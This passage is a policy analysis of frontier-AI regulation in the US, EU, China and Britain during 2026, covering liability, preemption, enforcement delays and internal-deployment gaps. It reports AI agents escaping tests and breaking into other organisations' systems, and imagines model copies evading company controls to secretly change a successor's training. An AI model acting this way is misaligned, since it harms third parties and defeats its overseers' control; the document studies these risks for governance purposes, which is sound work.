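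Some members of Congress were therefore thinking about transformative AI before Mythos. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted officials to study licensing and automated research, then make recommendations. The MONITOR Act would create a licence, and the SAFE AI Act would let an agency restrain automated research.

### Liability and state laws

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face in July. Damages would go to the victim, whereas a fine for breaking a safety rule goes to the government. Liability would also give developers a reason to prevent harms that officials did not anticipate, which fines do not cover. As under the Chinese court's opinion, though, a company could not pay damages beyond what it owns.

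Sponsors changed their position on preemption more than on any other issue over six months. The Great American AI Act would have displaced, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", though states could still have regulated what happened after deployment. The boundary is harder to draw than it looks, because the draft counted choosing a model's training objectives, training it and testing it before release as development.

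Bullock expects that courts would have read the phrase broadly, and cites a Supreme Court decision that struck down California's restriction on selling meat from certain pigs. Federal law barred states from interfering in how slaughterhouses operated, and the Court reasoned that a ban on sales "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, a state law about what a chatbot may say to children could count as regulating development if a company could comply only by training the model differently. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and might have displaced many state laws on children's chatbots. The draft contained no federal child safety rules to replace them.

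He worried more about laws that states had not yet written. A freeze until 2029 would have covered the years when he expects the risks to become more obvious and stricter state laws to become possible. According to Broadband Breakfast, the federal rules on transparency and auditing would have expired with the freeze unless Congress renewed them. If OpenAI's forecast of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is right, the rules would have expired soon after they were most needed.

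In July the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act were still proposing uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By December the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act all left stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, the Republican, welcomed the room it leaves for Utah to set its own safeguards. Under these bills, developers would have to follow both the federal rules and any stricter state ones, which supporters of preemption had wanted to prevent.

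### Eighteen months

Although the SAFE AI Act is about fast progress in AI, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, government evaluators would not have to start testing models until July 2028, four months after OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher. The EU gave developers of general-purpose models only a year.

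Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. Bullock, writing in a different context, makes a practical case for delay, arguing that a government cannot build the expertise to regulate complex technology in days or even months. Without tests, or standards to test against, evaluators could do little except sign off on what the company showed them. But during the delay, officials would have an emergency power and few inspectors of their own to tell them when to use it.

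Sanders and Casar's bill would instead stop advanced development first and let it resume only when the new department had finished its rules. A slow department would therefore hurt companies and their customers, whereas a slow agency under the SAFE AI Act would leave the public exposed to whatever companies built in the meantime.

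## Autumn 2026: Britain and the EU test the powers they have

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their tests and broke into other organisations' computers. The EU was about to gain legal powers over both companies, and Britain already had a large team of specialists testing new models. By early December the European Commission had questioned the two companies and was still assessing their replies. British ministers had refused to ban superintelligence, negotiated to keep their testers' access to new models, and used a cybersecurity bill to propose a new power over developers.

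### The Commission's first questions

Since 2 August the Commission has been able to use its powers under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act to question developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, request their withdrawal and impose fines. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation covers how a developer must give the Commission technical access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts. A company facing a fine can see the file and reply in writing to the preliminary findings, protections Anthropic did not have when the US government acted against Claude Fable 5 in June. The right to reply also slows the Commission.

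The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it demanded information from some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name them. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored a model's use after release. Nobody drafting the 2021 proposal had planned for an AI that might steal a model. At the same time, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules, probably more companies than it asked about safety.

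Developers have to answer. If one ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not replying.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

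OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, including whether developers ran their models in environments the models could not escape. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

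On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

### When a test goes wrong

The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers therefore doubt the Commission has a case. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission might answer that the break-ins count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it covers risks from a model's development.

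The Commission's argument would be strongest if a company was testing a model it already sold in the EU, because the exclusion for testing ends once a model is on the market. It would be weakest for a model that nobody outside the company had used, and Regnier's threat of a recall would not apply to unreleased models. Cornelißen writes that the Commission declined to comment on which versions were available in the EU.

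According to Euractiv, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. This favours the Commission, because it suggests the company did not assume that the exclusion freed it from reporting. But OpenAI may only have been cautious, and reporting an incident does not mean admitting a breach.

Lawyers had debated for years whether the Act covers models kept inside a company. If the Commission opens proceedings and wins, developers will have to treat their internal tests as regulated activity. If it loses, the EU's main AI law will not cover some of the dangers that most worry developers, but lawmakers will know which exclusion to amend.

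### What EU leaders said

In her September 2026 State of the Union address, von der Leyen went further than she had in 2025 and called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, Britain and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Days later the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which warned of "serious risks to safety and security" and cited AI systems that had circumvented testing safeguards.

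The Commission has no express power to do what von der Leyen asked for, because nothing in the AI Act limits how quickly the next model may improve.

On 9 October Virkkunen nevertheless said the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). This does not quite contradict von der Leyen, since a law could be adequate for handling an escaped agent but unable to slow research. Virkkunen also had a tactical reason to defend the Act, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's lawyers could have quoted her if she had admitted that it might not cover the summer's break-ins.

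That same day the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, held a special meeting. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists the subjects as loss-of-control incidents, recursive self-improvement and how well people can monitor what a model is doing. AI developers have the same worries. The panel can issue an alert by a simple majority vote, and the alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate a model or request measures. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

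The Commission has few people to follow up such an alert and oversee every developer of the most capable models. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That figure emerged after Anthropic announced Mythos, which raised questions about whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The Commission can also bring in independent experts, and it gets help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Anthropic has offered access to Mythos.

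The Commission's slow pace may be a bigger problem than its staffing. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and formal proceedings may not open until January. The Commission would begin working towards preliminary findings only after that, and OpenAI could respond to them before any fine. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, while the Commission was still examining what had happened in the summer. Such delays can happen even if officials don't doubt the developers' forecasts, because they are following a careful procedure that works better for products that change slowly.

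### Britain refuses a ban

Andy Burnham became prime minister in the summer of 2026, and his government disbanded the science and technology department (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*). Burnham gave the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. In 2024 Labour had promised a law on the most powerful AI models, but it still had not passed one.

By early September members of the House of Lords had called for emergency powers, including an "AI kill switch", to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). On 8 September a Labour MP, Alex Sobel, introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the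 civil service, asked Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel had used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law, and such bills rarely pass without the government's support.

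At the Labour Party conference, Narayan argued against legislating on the grounds that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position under English law" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer can train a model lawfully if it owns or licenses the material. If it uses unlicensed material, the owners can sue, but the developer has probably not committed a crime. The law also does little about models trained abroad. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain for copying its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that part of its claim because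 it had no evidence that the training took place there.

Even if Narayan were right about the law, copyright would be a poor safeguard against superintelligence. It protects authors' income, so a rich enough company could satisfy it by paying them. It would also leave Britain exposed to any superintelligence built in California or Hangzhou.

### The measures of 12 October

Narayan does not sound like a disbeliever, though a disbelieving minister might have argued the same way. In his speech of 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and promised to "legislate wherever necessary". His written statement to Parliament that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), compares AI with the steam engine and the internet and adds that it could be more consequential than either. The 2023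 white paper compared AI with electricity and the internet but did not suggest that it might surpass them.

What Narayan announced was mostly practical:

- The government would extend a programme that uses frontier AI to find weaknesses in its own computer systems. Two pilots had found and dealt with 1,352 vulnerabilities across 18 departments.
- Officials would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm.
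- AISI had begun testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.
- Ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords, to deal with loss of control and the reporting of near misses.
- The government would explore how British hardware expertise could help outsiders verify what developers say about their systems.

Most of these measures make Britain better at withstanding an incident, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to do. They are useful whether or not the forecasts prove right, since a hospital with fewer software flaws is safer from criminals today and from a runaway agent later. But according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the government also expected an incident involving agents to unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies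 it is designed for. In the same press release, Narayan told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, but he had no general power to make them comply.

### A power over suppliers

A week later the government tabled an amendment to the cyber bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stop them recurring. The government would set out the details later in secondary legislation, after consulting the industry.

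Smith (2026) reads the new clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the law as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, even if anyone could download that model.

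If an American company's agent shut down a British water utility's pumps, for example, ministers could demand to know why and order tests of the underlying model. This would be a real change, because British testers have so far depended on companies' consent. But the clause applies only when a model is supplied to a customer, so it seems it would not cover a stronger model that the same company kept for its own research and supplied to nobody in Britain.

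Smith's main complaint is that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps a single day to examine it. Smith also fears that developers will keep their best models out of Britain, a reasonable fear because the country depends on foreign models for its cyber defence. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain, compared with 11% in the EU. But Britain had no law on frontier AI at the time, so its 7% must have had other causes.

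### Ten gaps in a voluntary system

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which oversees the business department, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the fullest official account so far of the gaps in Britain's oversight of frontier AI. The committee observes that the country has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. AISI has depended on companies' cooperation, and nothing guarantees that they will let it test a model before release, disclose an incident or act when its assessment differs from their own. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, concludes that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

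The table lists the ten gaps the committee identified, alongside comparable rules that already exist elsewhere. Several of these rules are weak, but they show that rules to fill most of the gaps would have precedents.

| Missing in Britain | A comparable rule elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | California defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and financial damage |
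| Legal powers to get access to models | The European Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 |
| Independent verification of safety claims | The EU's code of practice calls for external evaluators, with exceptions |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company | California requires safety frameworks to cover extensive internal use |
| Evidence of safety before release | China requires a security assessment before some public launches |
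| Compulsory incident reporting | The EU and California both require it |
| Power to restrict or halt deployment | The Commission can request a restriction, withdrawal or recall and fine a company that refuses |
| Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open weights | The EU gives open models with systemic risk no exemption from its duties, but cannot recall copies |
| Liability and redress | China's top court has told judges how to assign fault |
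| Protection for whistleblowers | California protects employees who work on severe risks |

No country has filled all ten gaps. The rules on internal use and irreversible release are the weakest, and these are the two cases where a regulator that waits for a product to reach customers may act too late.

The committee did not need to accept the developers' forecasts to reach these conclusions. It relies on OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade, which is closer to what one would expect from a successful ordinary technology than from a second industrial revolution. The committee's case for regulation is that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that agents escaping from tests have damaged that trust. A politician who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy could vote for a power to stop dangerous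 models on those grounds.

Reports like this one do not bind the government. The committee concedes that no single approach would be enough and suggests combining targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. Even if Britain filled every gap in its own rules, it might have trouble enforcing them, because most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside its jurisdiction.

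### Skill and legal power

In the October speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories before 1833, but that they achieved little until the government appointed inspectors, at first only four. Narayan concluded that laws need expert institutions behind them. The EU in 2026 is a little like Britain before the inspectors, with an extensive law and few people to enforce it. Britain's AISI, by contrast, has more than 100 technical specialists, compared with the 40 people working on safety at the EU's AI Office, but no developer is required to give AISI access.

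Ministers had to negotiate to keep even voluntary access to the most powerful models before release. Narayan's written statement describes weeks of discussions with developers and the US government "to retain access", including at a gathering that the King held for AI companies in Scotland. The talks succeeded, but an inspector with a legal right of access would not have needed them. Even so, a British right of access might have little effect on a company that could launch elsewhere.

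AISI could not stop the release of a new model even if it found that the model could take down a power grid. The Commission could act once the model was on sale in Europe, but it would first need evidence, which its own staff might take months to gather. The obvious solution is for Britain to share its test results with European regulators, and von der Leyen has promised closer cooperation with Britain. But developers may object. Some of them probably give AISI access to their models because it is not a regulator, and they might give it less if its findings could lead to a Commission fine.

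## How far disbelief explains the rules

Several of these governments have talked about AI in the developers' terms while writing rules for an ordinary technology, or writing none. A weak rule is therefore poor evidence of what the regulator who wrote it believed. Comparing governments doesn't isolate the effect of disbelief either, because Brussels and Washington differ in their legal powers, industries and voters as well as in their forecasts. A better test is to find one body whose interests stayed roughly the same while its view of AI changed, and see whether its rules changed too. By this test, disbelief mattered, but it does more to explain what rules cover than whether governments passed any.

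### One administration, before and after Mythos

The Trump administration comes closest to a natural experiment. Its president, rivalry with China and dislike of state AI laws were the same before and after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. By mid-June, officials who had dismissed national security concerns about AI, in Bullock's account, had set up voluntary testing and in effect forced Claude Fable 5 off the market. The most likely reason is that they had changed their minds about what models could do.

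But their new belief, that Mythos was good at hacking, was fairly narrow. Someone who fully holds the ordinary-technology view could still want the government to test a hacking tool. Accepting that AI will soon automate its own research is a much bigger step. The one binding measure, in June, concerned a software vulnerability, and the accord on superintelligence was voluntary.

The change also had limits. Two days after Trump signed the June order on voluntary testing, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

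Rivalry with China complicates the test, because officials with the same interest can favor different policies as their beliefs change. In 2025 the administration thought beating China meant removing rules. Once a model could break into computer systems, beating China also meant keeping that model away from Chinese users, which an export control does. The rivalry helps explain why officials chose an export control, and their new belief about hacking explains why they did so in June 2026 rather than a year earlier.

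Public opinion may also have mattered. An Annenberg survey from early 2026, cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), found that 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. So the administration had a political reason to act as well as a security one.

Similar comparisons elsewhere are less helpful. The EU's national governments reversed their position on general-purpose systems only six days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the release to have been the cause. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and later signed SB 53, but the bill had changed a great deal in between, and there is little sign that his forecast for AI had changed.

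### What Trahan says changed her mind

Representative Lori Trahan has given the most direct account of a legislator responding to a model. In an article for CommonWealth Beacon, she described Mythos and the lack of any federal law on such systems, then wrote, "After Mythos, I went to work trying to change that." That work led her and Jay Obernolte to write the draft Great American AI Act. Trahan told Hendrix that Mythos had shown "in an instant" that AI carries enormous risk.

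Trahan's account of her motives is more credible because acting on them drew political opposition, though politicians often tidy up such accounts afterwards. Days before the draft's release, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation began running advertisements in her home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Progressives there also objected, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports. She could have expressed concern about AI with much less opposition.

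Even so, Trahan had already supported more oversight of AI for years, so Mythos did not convert a disbeliever. She seems to have become willing to concede more to get that oversight. Many of her arguments would also apply to an ordinary technology. She recalled a Brooks Brothers factory in Haverhill that closed in 2020, and compared AI companies with the social media companies that Congress had failed to regulate.

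Trahan's draft also shows that a believer can write cautious provisions that a sceptic who wanted evidence could have written too. She expects AI to be "the most consequential technology of our generation". But she observed that chief executives were predicting mass job losses by 2030 while the employment data did not clearly show an effect, and she asked what Congress was supposed to do with that information. To collect more, the draft would have created a research hub in the Labor Department within 90 days, tracked job flows in at least 15 occupations and made employers disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

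### The rival explanations

Other motives could have produced many of the same rules. For each motive, the table gives the result to expect if it were the main cause, along with one case that fits and one that doesn't.

| Explanation | What one would expect | A case that fits | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in near-term transformative AI | Rules tighten when officials see a striking new capability | The US turn after Mythos | Von der Leyen accepted short forecasts in May 2025, and the Commission proposed delaying its high-risk rules that November |
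| Competition with other countries | Governments avoid burdening their own companies | Trump's repeal of Biden's order | The EU imposed duties on general-purpose models while its own companies were trying to catch up |
| Lobbying | Rules resemble what large companies ask for | California's SB 53 resembles Anthropic's 2024 proposal | The export control on Anthropic's own model |
| Legal competence | Officials regulate whatever their existing powers reach | Biden used a defence statute and Trump used export law | Britain's Parliament could pass a frontier AI law and has not |
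| Federalism | States act when Congress does not, and Washington tries to stop them | The laws in California, New York and Illinois | The newest federal bills leave stronger state laws in place |
| No frontier developers at home | Places with little to lose write the strictest rules | The EU has stricter rules than the US government | California's legislature passed SB 1047 despite its many AI companies |
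| Waiting for proof | Governments start with reporting duties and go further after an incident | SB 53, then tougher federal bills after the break-in at Hugging Face | The EU set duties on systemic risk before any comparable incident |

The limits of the EU's legal powers explain much of the form of its AI Act. The EU adopted the Act mainly under its treaty power to harmonise the internal market, and national security remains the responsibility of member states. Lawyers working under that power would have written about products and markets even if they had expected superintelligence soon. The EU later added duties on large models under the same power, so that power cannot explain why the 2021 draft left those models out.

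Officials can use competition to support opposite conclusions, so knowing that an official wants to beat China does not tell you which rules that official will support. Trump used it in 2025 to argue for fewer rules. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a joint article by Obernolte and Trahan in Bloomberg Government, uses it to make the case for a federal law, because other countries were already shaping AI standards around their own interests.

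**Lobbying** is harder to separate from belief, because some of the lobbyists are developers who forecast transformative AI. OpenAI was already trying to build AGI when it opposed SB 1047, and a legislator who agreed with it could also have expected powerful AI. The lobbies also wanted different things. Hendrix lists two technology trade associations among the supporters of Trahan's draft and the labour federation AFL-CIO among the critics of its preemption clause. NetChoice, another industry group, liked much of the draft but complained of an "aggressive auditing regime", Roll Call reports. Lobbyists also include campaigners such as ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction and that drafted the British bill to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

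Lobbying can also work by changing what officials believe. Cybersecurity Dive reports that national security experts worry about the US government's dependence on the industry for expertise, which could let companies steer their own regulators. An official who learns about a model's abilities from its developer may sincerely hold whatever view suits that developer.

Waiting for proof is the explanation easiest to confuse with disbelief, because in both cases people do little until something happens. But someone waiting for proof should welcome monitoring, while a firm disbeliever should find it pointless. By that test, Newsom's signing of SB 53 looks more like waiting. Trahan's article lists the arguments for delay that she had heard in Washington: Congress had plenty of time, the market would sort things out, or the states were already doing good work. Only the first depends on how fast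 AI will advance.

### Alarm without laws, and controls without alarm

Before Mythos appeared, British ministers already accepted that AGI was possible. In January 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two weeks later a government whip, Lord Leong, told the Lords that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Britain still had no frontier AI law by December.

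Congress has a similar record. In the summer of 2026, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A member convinced of the danger still needs party leaders to schedule a vote and a majority to win it.

Sceptical officials have also backed measures to test or restrict advanced AI. David Sacks dismissed AGI as overhyped but had co-signed the introduction to a plan that recommended testing frontier models. Howard Lutnick's department imposed the export control on Fable 5 despite his scepticism about AI safety. He may only have been carrying out a White House decision, but either way the control did not depend on his being worried about AI safety.

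Belief in the forecasts is neither necessary nor sufficient for a rule, but it seems to matter more for certain clauses. A limit on how fast models may improve makes little sense unless its author thinks that speed is dangerous. None of the rival explanations would lead us to expect such a limit, and if lobbying shaped the rule, we would expect it to be left out. The same is true, to a lesser degree, of duties that apply before a company's own staff use a model. Such clauses appeared in SB 1047 in 2024 and in the SAFE AI Act in 2026, and the sponsors of both had said they feared catastrophe. The EU is an exception, because its negotiators borrowed their list of risks from elsewhere.

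### What surveys can tell us

No public survey appears to have asked sitting legislators in any of the four jurisdictions when they expect transformative AI. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), a YouGov poll of British MPs, reports that 44% felt optimistic about AI and only 23% felt they understood its implications for citizens and society. Neither figure indicates when MPs expect transformative AI.

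The nearest substitute covers American national security practitioners. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026, of whom 87% worked or had worked for the US government. They found that:

- 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and 80% by 2035, with superintelligence about five years later;
- 87% put the chance of AI operating outside human control within ten years at 10% or more;
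- the median estimate of that chance was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

These current and former officials expected AGI within six years, which is later than some developers forecast but still near-term. In their written answers, they agreed almost unanimously that their colleagues in the national security community underestimate the pace of AI progress.

The sample has serious limits. The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the survey, recruited people through its professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so the survey may have attracted those who already cared about AI. It had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Only 17% of respondents with government experience, roughly 16 people including staff, had worked in or for Congress. Mauro (2026) points out in *What 111 National Security Practitioners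 and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that the survey opened just after the announcement of Mythos and closed just before news of the break-in at Hugging Face. With no earlier round for comparison, nobody can tell whether Mythos changed respondents' minds or they already held these views.

### The charge that officials believe too much

Some critics think governments have the opposite problem. Salvaggio argues that officials have accepted a goal nobody has defined. In one interview, Biden's former AI adviser Ben Buchanan and the journalist Ezra Klein moved between several meanings of AGI and settled on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio says this definition could also describe a calculator. Salvaggio also warns of "generality debt", the habit of putting off difficult decisions in the hope that AGI will resolve them. One example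 is accepting higher energy use now because a future system might fix the climate.

The AI Now Institute adds that the prospect of AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing AI harms people. It cites the 1980s, when fear of Japanese dominance helped persuade the Reagan administration to spend a billion dollars on an ambitious AI programme that failed. The institute also thinks warnings of catastrophe intensify the AI race, because they make AI look so powerful that America must keep it from China. The export control on Fable 5 a year later is roughly what one would expect if that argument is right.

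Some recent events support these critics. The EU postponed its rules on everyday uses of AI but not those on the most capable models, and the US Justice Department joined the lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act. Officials may also be more alarmed than specialists in some cases. In the national security survey, 70% of respondents said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons development. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch event that this was more agreement than she usually heard from people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience.

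But governments have not ignored present harms. The EU's Digital Omnibus added a ban on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images, China's binding rules deal mostly with present harms, and Trahan's draft covered both layoffs and catastrophic risk. The critics' doubts about capability are also outdated. Salvaggio relied on a survey from early 2025, and the AI Now Institute cited scholars who say AI can only remix what people have already made, but models have since solved a Millennium Prize problem.

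The charge that AGI talk serves the industry does not depend on those doubts, and both it and the charge of disbelief can be true. Officials can believe that AI will be immensely powerful without believing that anyone might lose control of it. Believing in its power gives them a reason to help their own companies build it sooner, but only believing that control might be lost gives them a reason to make those companies slow down. Trump's September speech to the United Nations expressed a belief in AI's power.

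## Which provisions would still work if the developers are right

Suppose the developers' forecasts come true on time. By March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, AI systems do most AI research. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before selling them, and very large numbers of agents are at work. Anthropic already used versions of Claude Opus 4.7 "substantially internally" before releasing it, as Pistillo notes. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that nearly two billion agents could soon exist, an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models.

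A hypothetical large Californian developer finishes a new model in January 2028 and sets 100,000 copies of it to work designing its successor. The company plans to sell a weaker version of the new model in August. In March, some of the copies get round the company's controls and secretly begin changing how the successor is trained.

A provision passes the test if it applies to this model in March, has taken effect by then, and gives somebody outside the company a realistic way to enforce it. A provision that fails can still be worth having. The EU's ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people would do nothing about the runaway copies, but it has a different purpose.

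In the table, "works if amended" means lawmakers could fix the provision while keeping its basic design. A dash means the jurisdiction has no clear example.

| Provision | EU | United States | China | Britain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of intended uses | High-risk list in the AI Act | Colorado's AI Act | Rules on AI companions | – | Fails |
| Labelling | Marking of AI-generated content | – | Content labelling measures | – | Fails |
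| Duties that start at release | Detailed model reports under the code of practice | California's public reports on new models | Security assessment of some public services | – | Fails |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations in three states | – | – | Works if amended |
| Company-size trigger | None for systemic risk | Revenue above $500 million in three states | – | – | Works if amended |
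| Published safety framework | Code of practice | Laws in three states | – | – | Works if amended |
| Registration | Notice to the Commission under Article 52 | Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois | Algorithm filing for some public services | – | Works in the EU for models bound for its market; elsewhere, works if amended |
| Incident reporting | Article 55 and the code | Laws in three states | Reports of illegal content | Ministers are considering it | Works in the EU for models the Act covers; elsewhere, works if amended |
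| Whistleblower protection | General directive | California and Illinois | – | General employment law | Works |
| Government testing | Article 92 | Voluntary tests before release | No regular programme | AISI, with the developer's consent | Works if amended |
| Power to stop | Article 93 | Export controls | Suspension of public services | – | Works if amended |
| Liability | General product liability law | General state law | Supreme People's Court opinion | General negligence law | Fails against a catastrophe |

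### Uses, labels and releases

The EU's rules on high-risk uses start in December 2027, early enough for the imagined company, but the listed uses don't include designing another model, which is what the company is doing. The Commission can add uses only under the eight existing headings. Lawmakers could create a ninth for AI research, but the rules would still depend on the provider's description of what its model is for, and the provider of a general-purpose model can truthfully describe it as an assistant for almost anything.

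Labelling fails for a simpler reason. China's labels show people that a video or an article came from AI, but the public never sees the code that the 100,000 copies write for one another.

Duties that start at release would not apply to the company until August, five months after the trouble began. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, attribute such gaps to three assumptions that lawmakers inherited from product regulation: companies finish developing a product before they deploy it, the risk comes from outside users, and duties should begin when the product enters the market. None of these assumptions holds for a model that is helping to build the next one.

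A check in August would also examine a more restricted system than the one that caused the trouble in March. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let an internal model run code on their servers, change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Even a thorough release test, passed honestly, could therefore reveal little about what had happened in March.

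Concern about this gap has spread beyond AI safety specialists. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses "behind closed doors". Toh wrote the piece for the Brennan Center, an institute that works mainly on democracy and justice. In October, AISI observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". It added that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

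It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use, though Kwon and Casper think it probably does. Even if it does, the Commission would learn little about the imagined model. Under the code of practice, a developer must submit a detailed report, with test results and a description of what the model can do, only when it places the model on the market. Until then, the main document is the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

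### What happens during an 18-month wait

A provision also has to take effect in time. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), it finds that the cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Over a wait of *m* months, the cost would therefore fall by a factor of

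**13^(m/12)**

For 18 months this is 13^1.5, or about 47. The table applies the same rate to some actual and proposed delays.

| Provision | Approximate wait | Fall in the cost of a given score |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, from signature to start | 3 months | 1.9-fold |
| EU duties on general-purpose models, from the Act's entry into force | 12 months | 13-fold |
| EU high-risk uses, extra wait under the Digital Omnibus | 16 months | 31-fold |
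| Illinois audits, from signature to start | 18 months | 47-fold |
| Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act, from passage to start | 18 months | 47-fold |
| EU fines for general-purpose models, from the Act's entry into force | 24 months | 169-fold |

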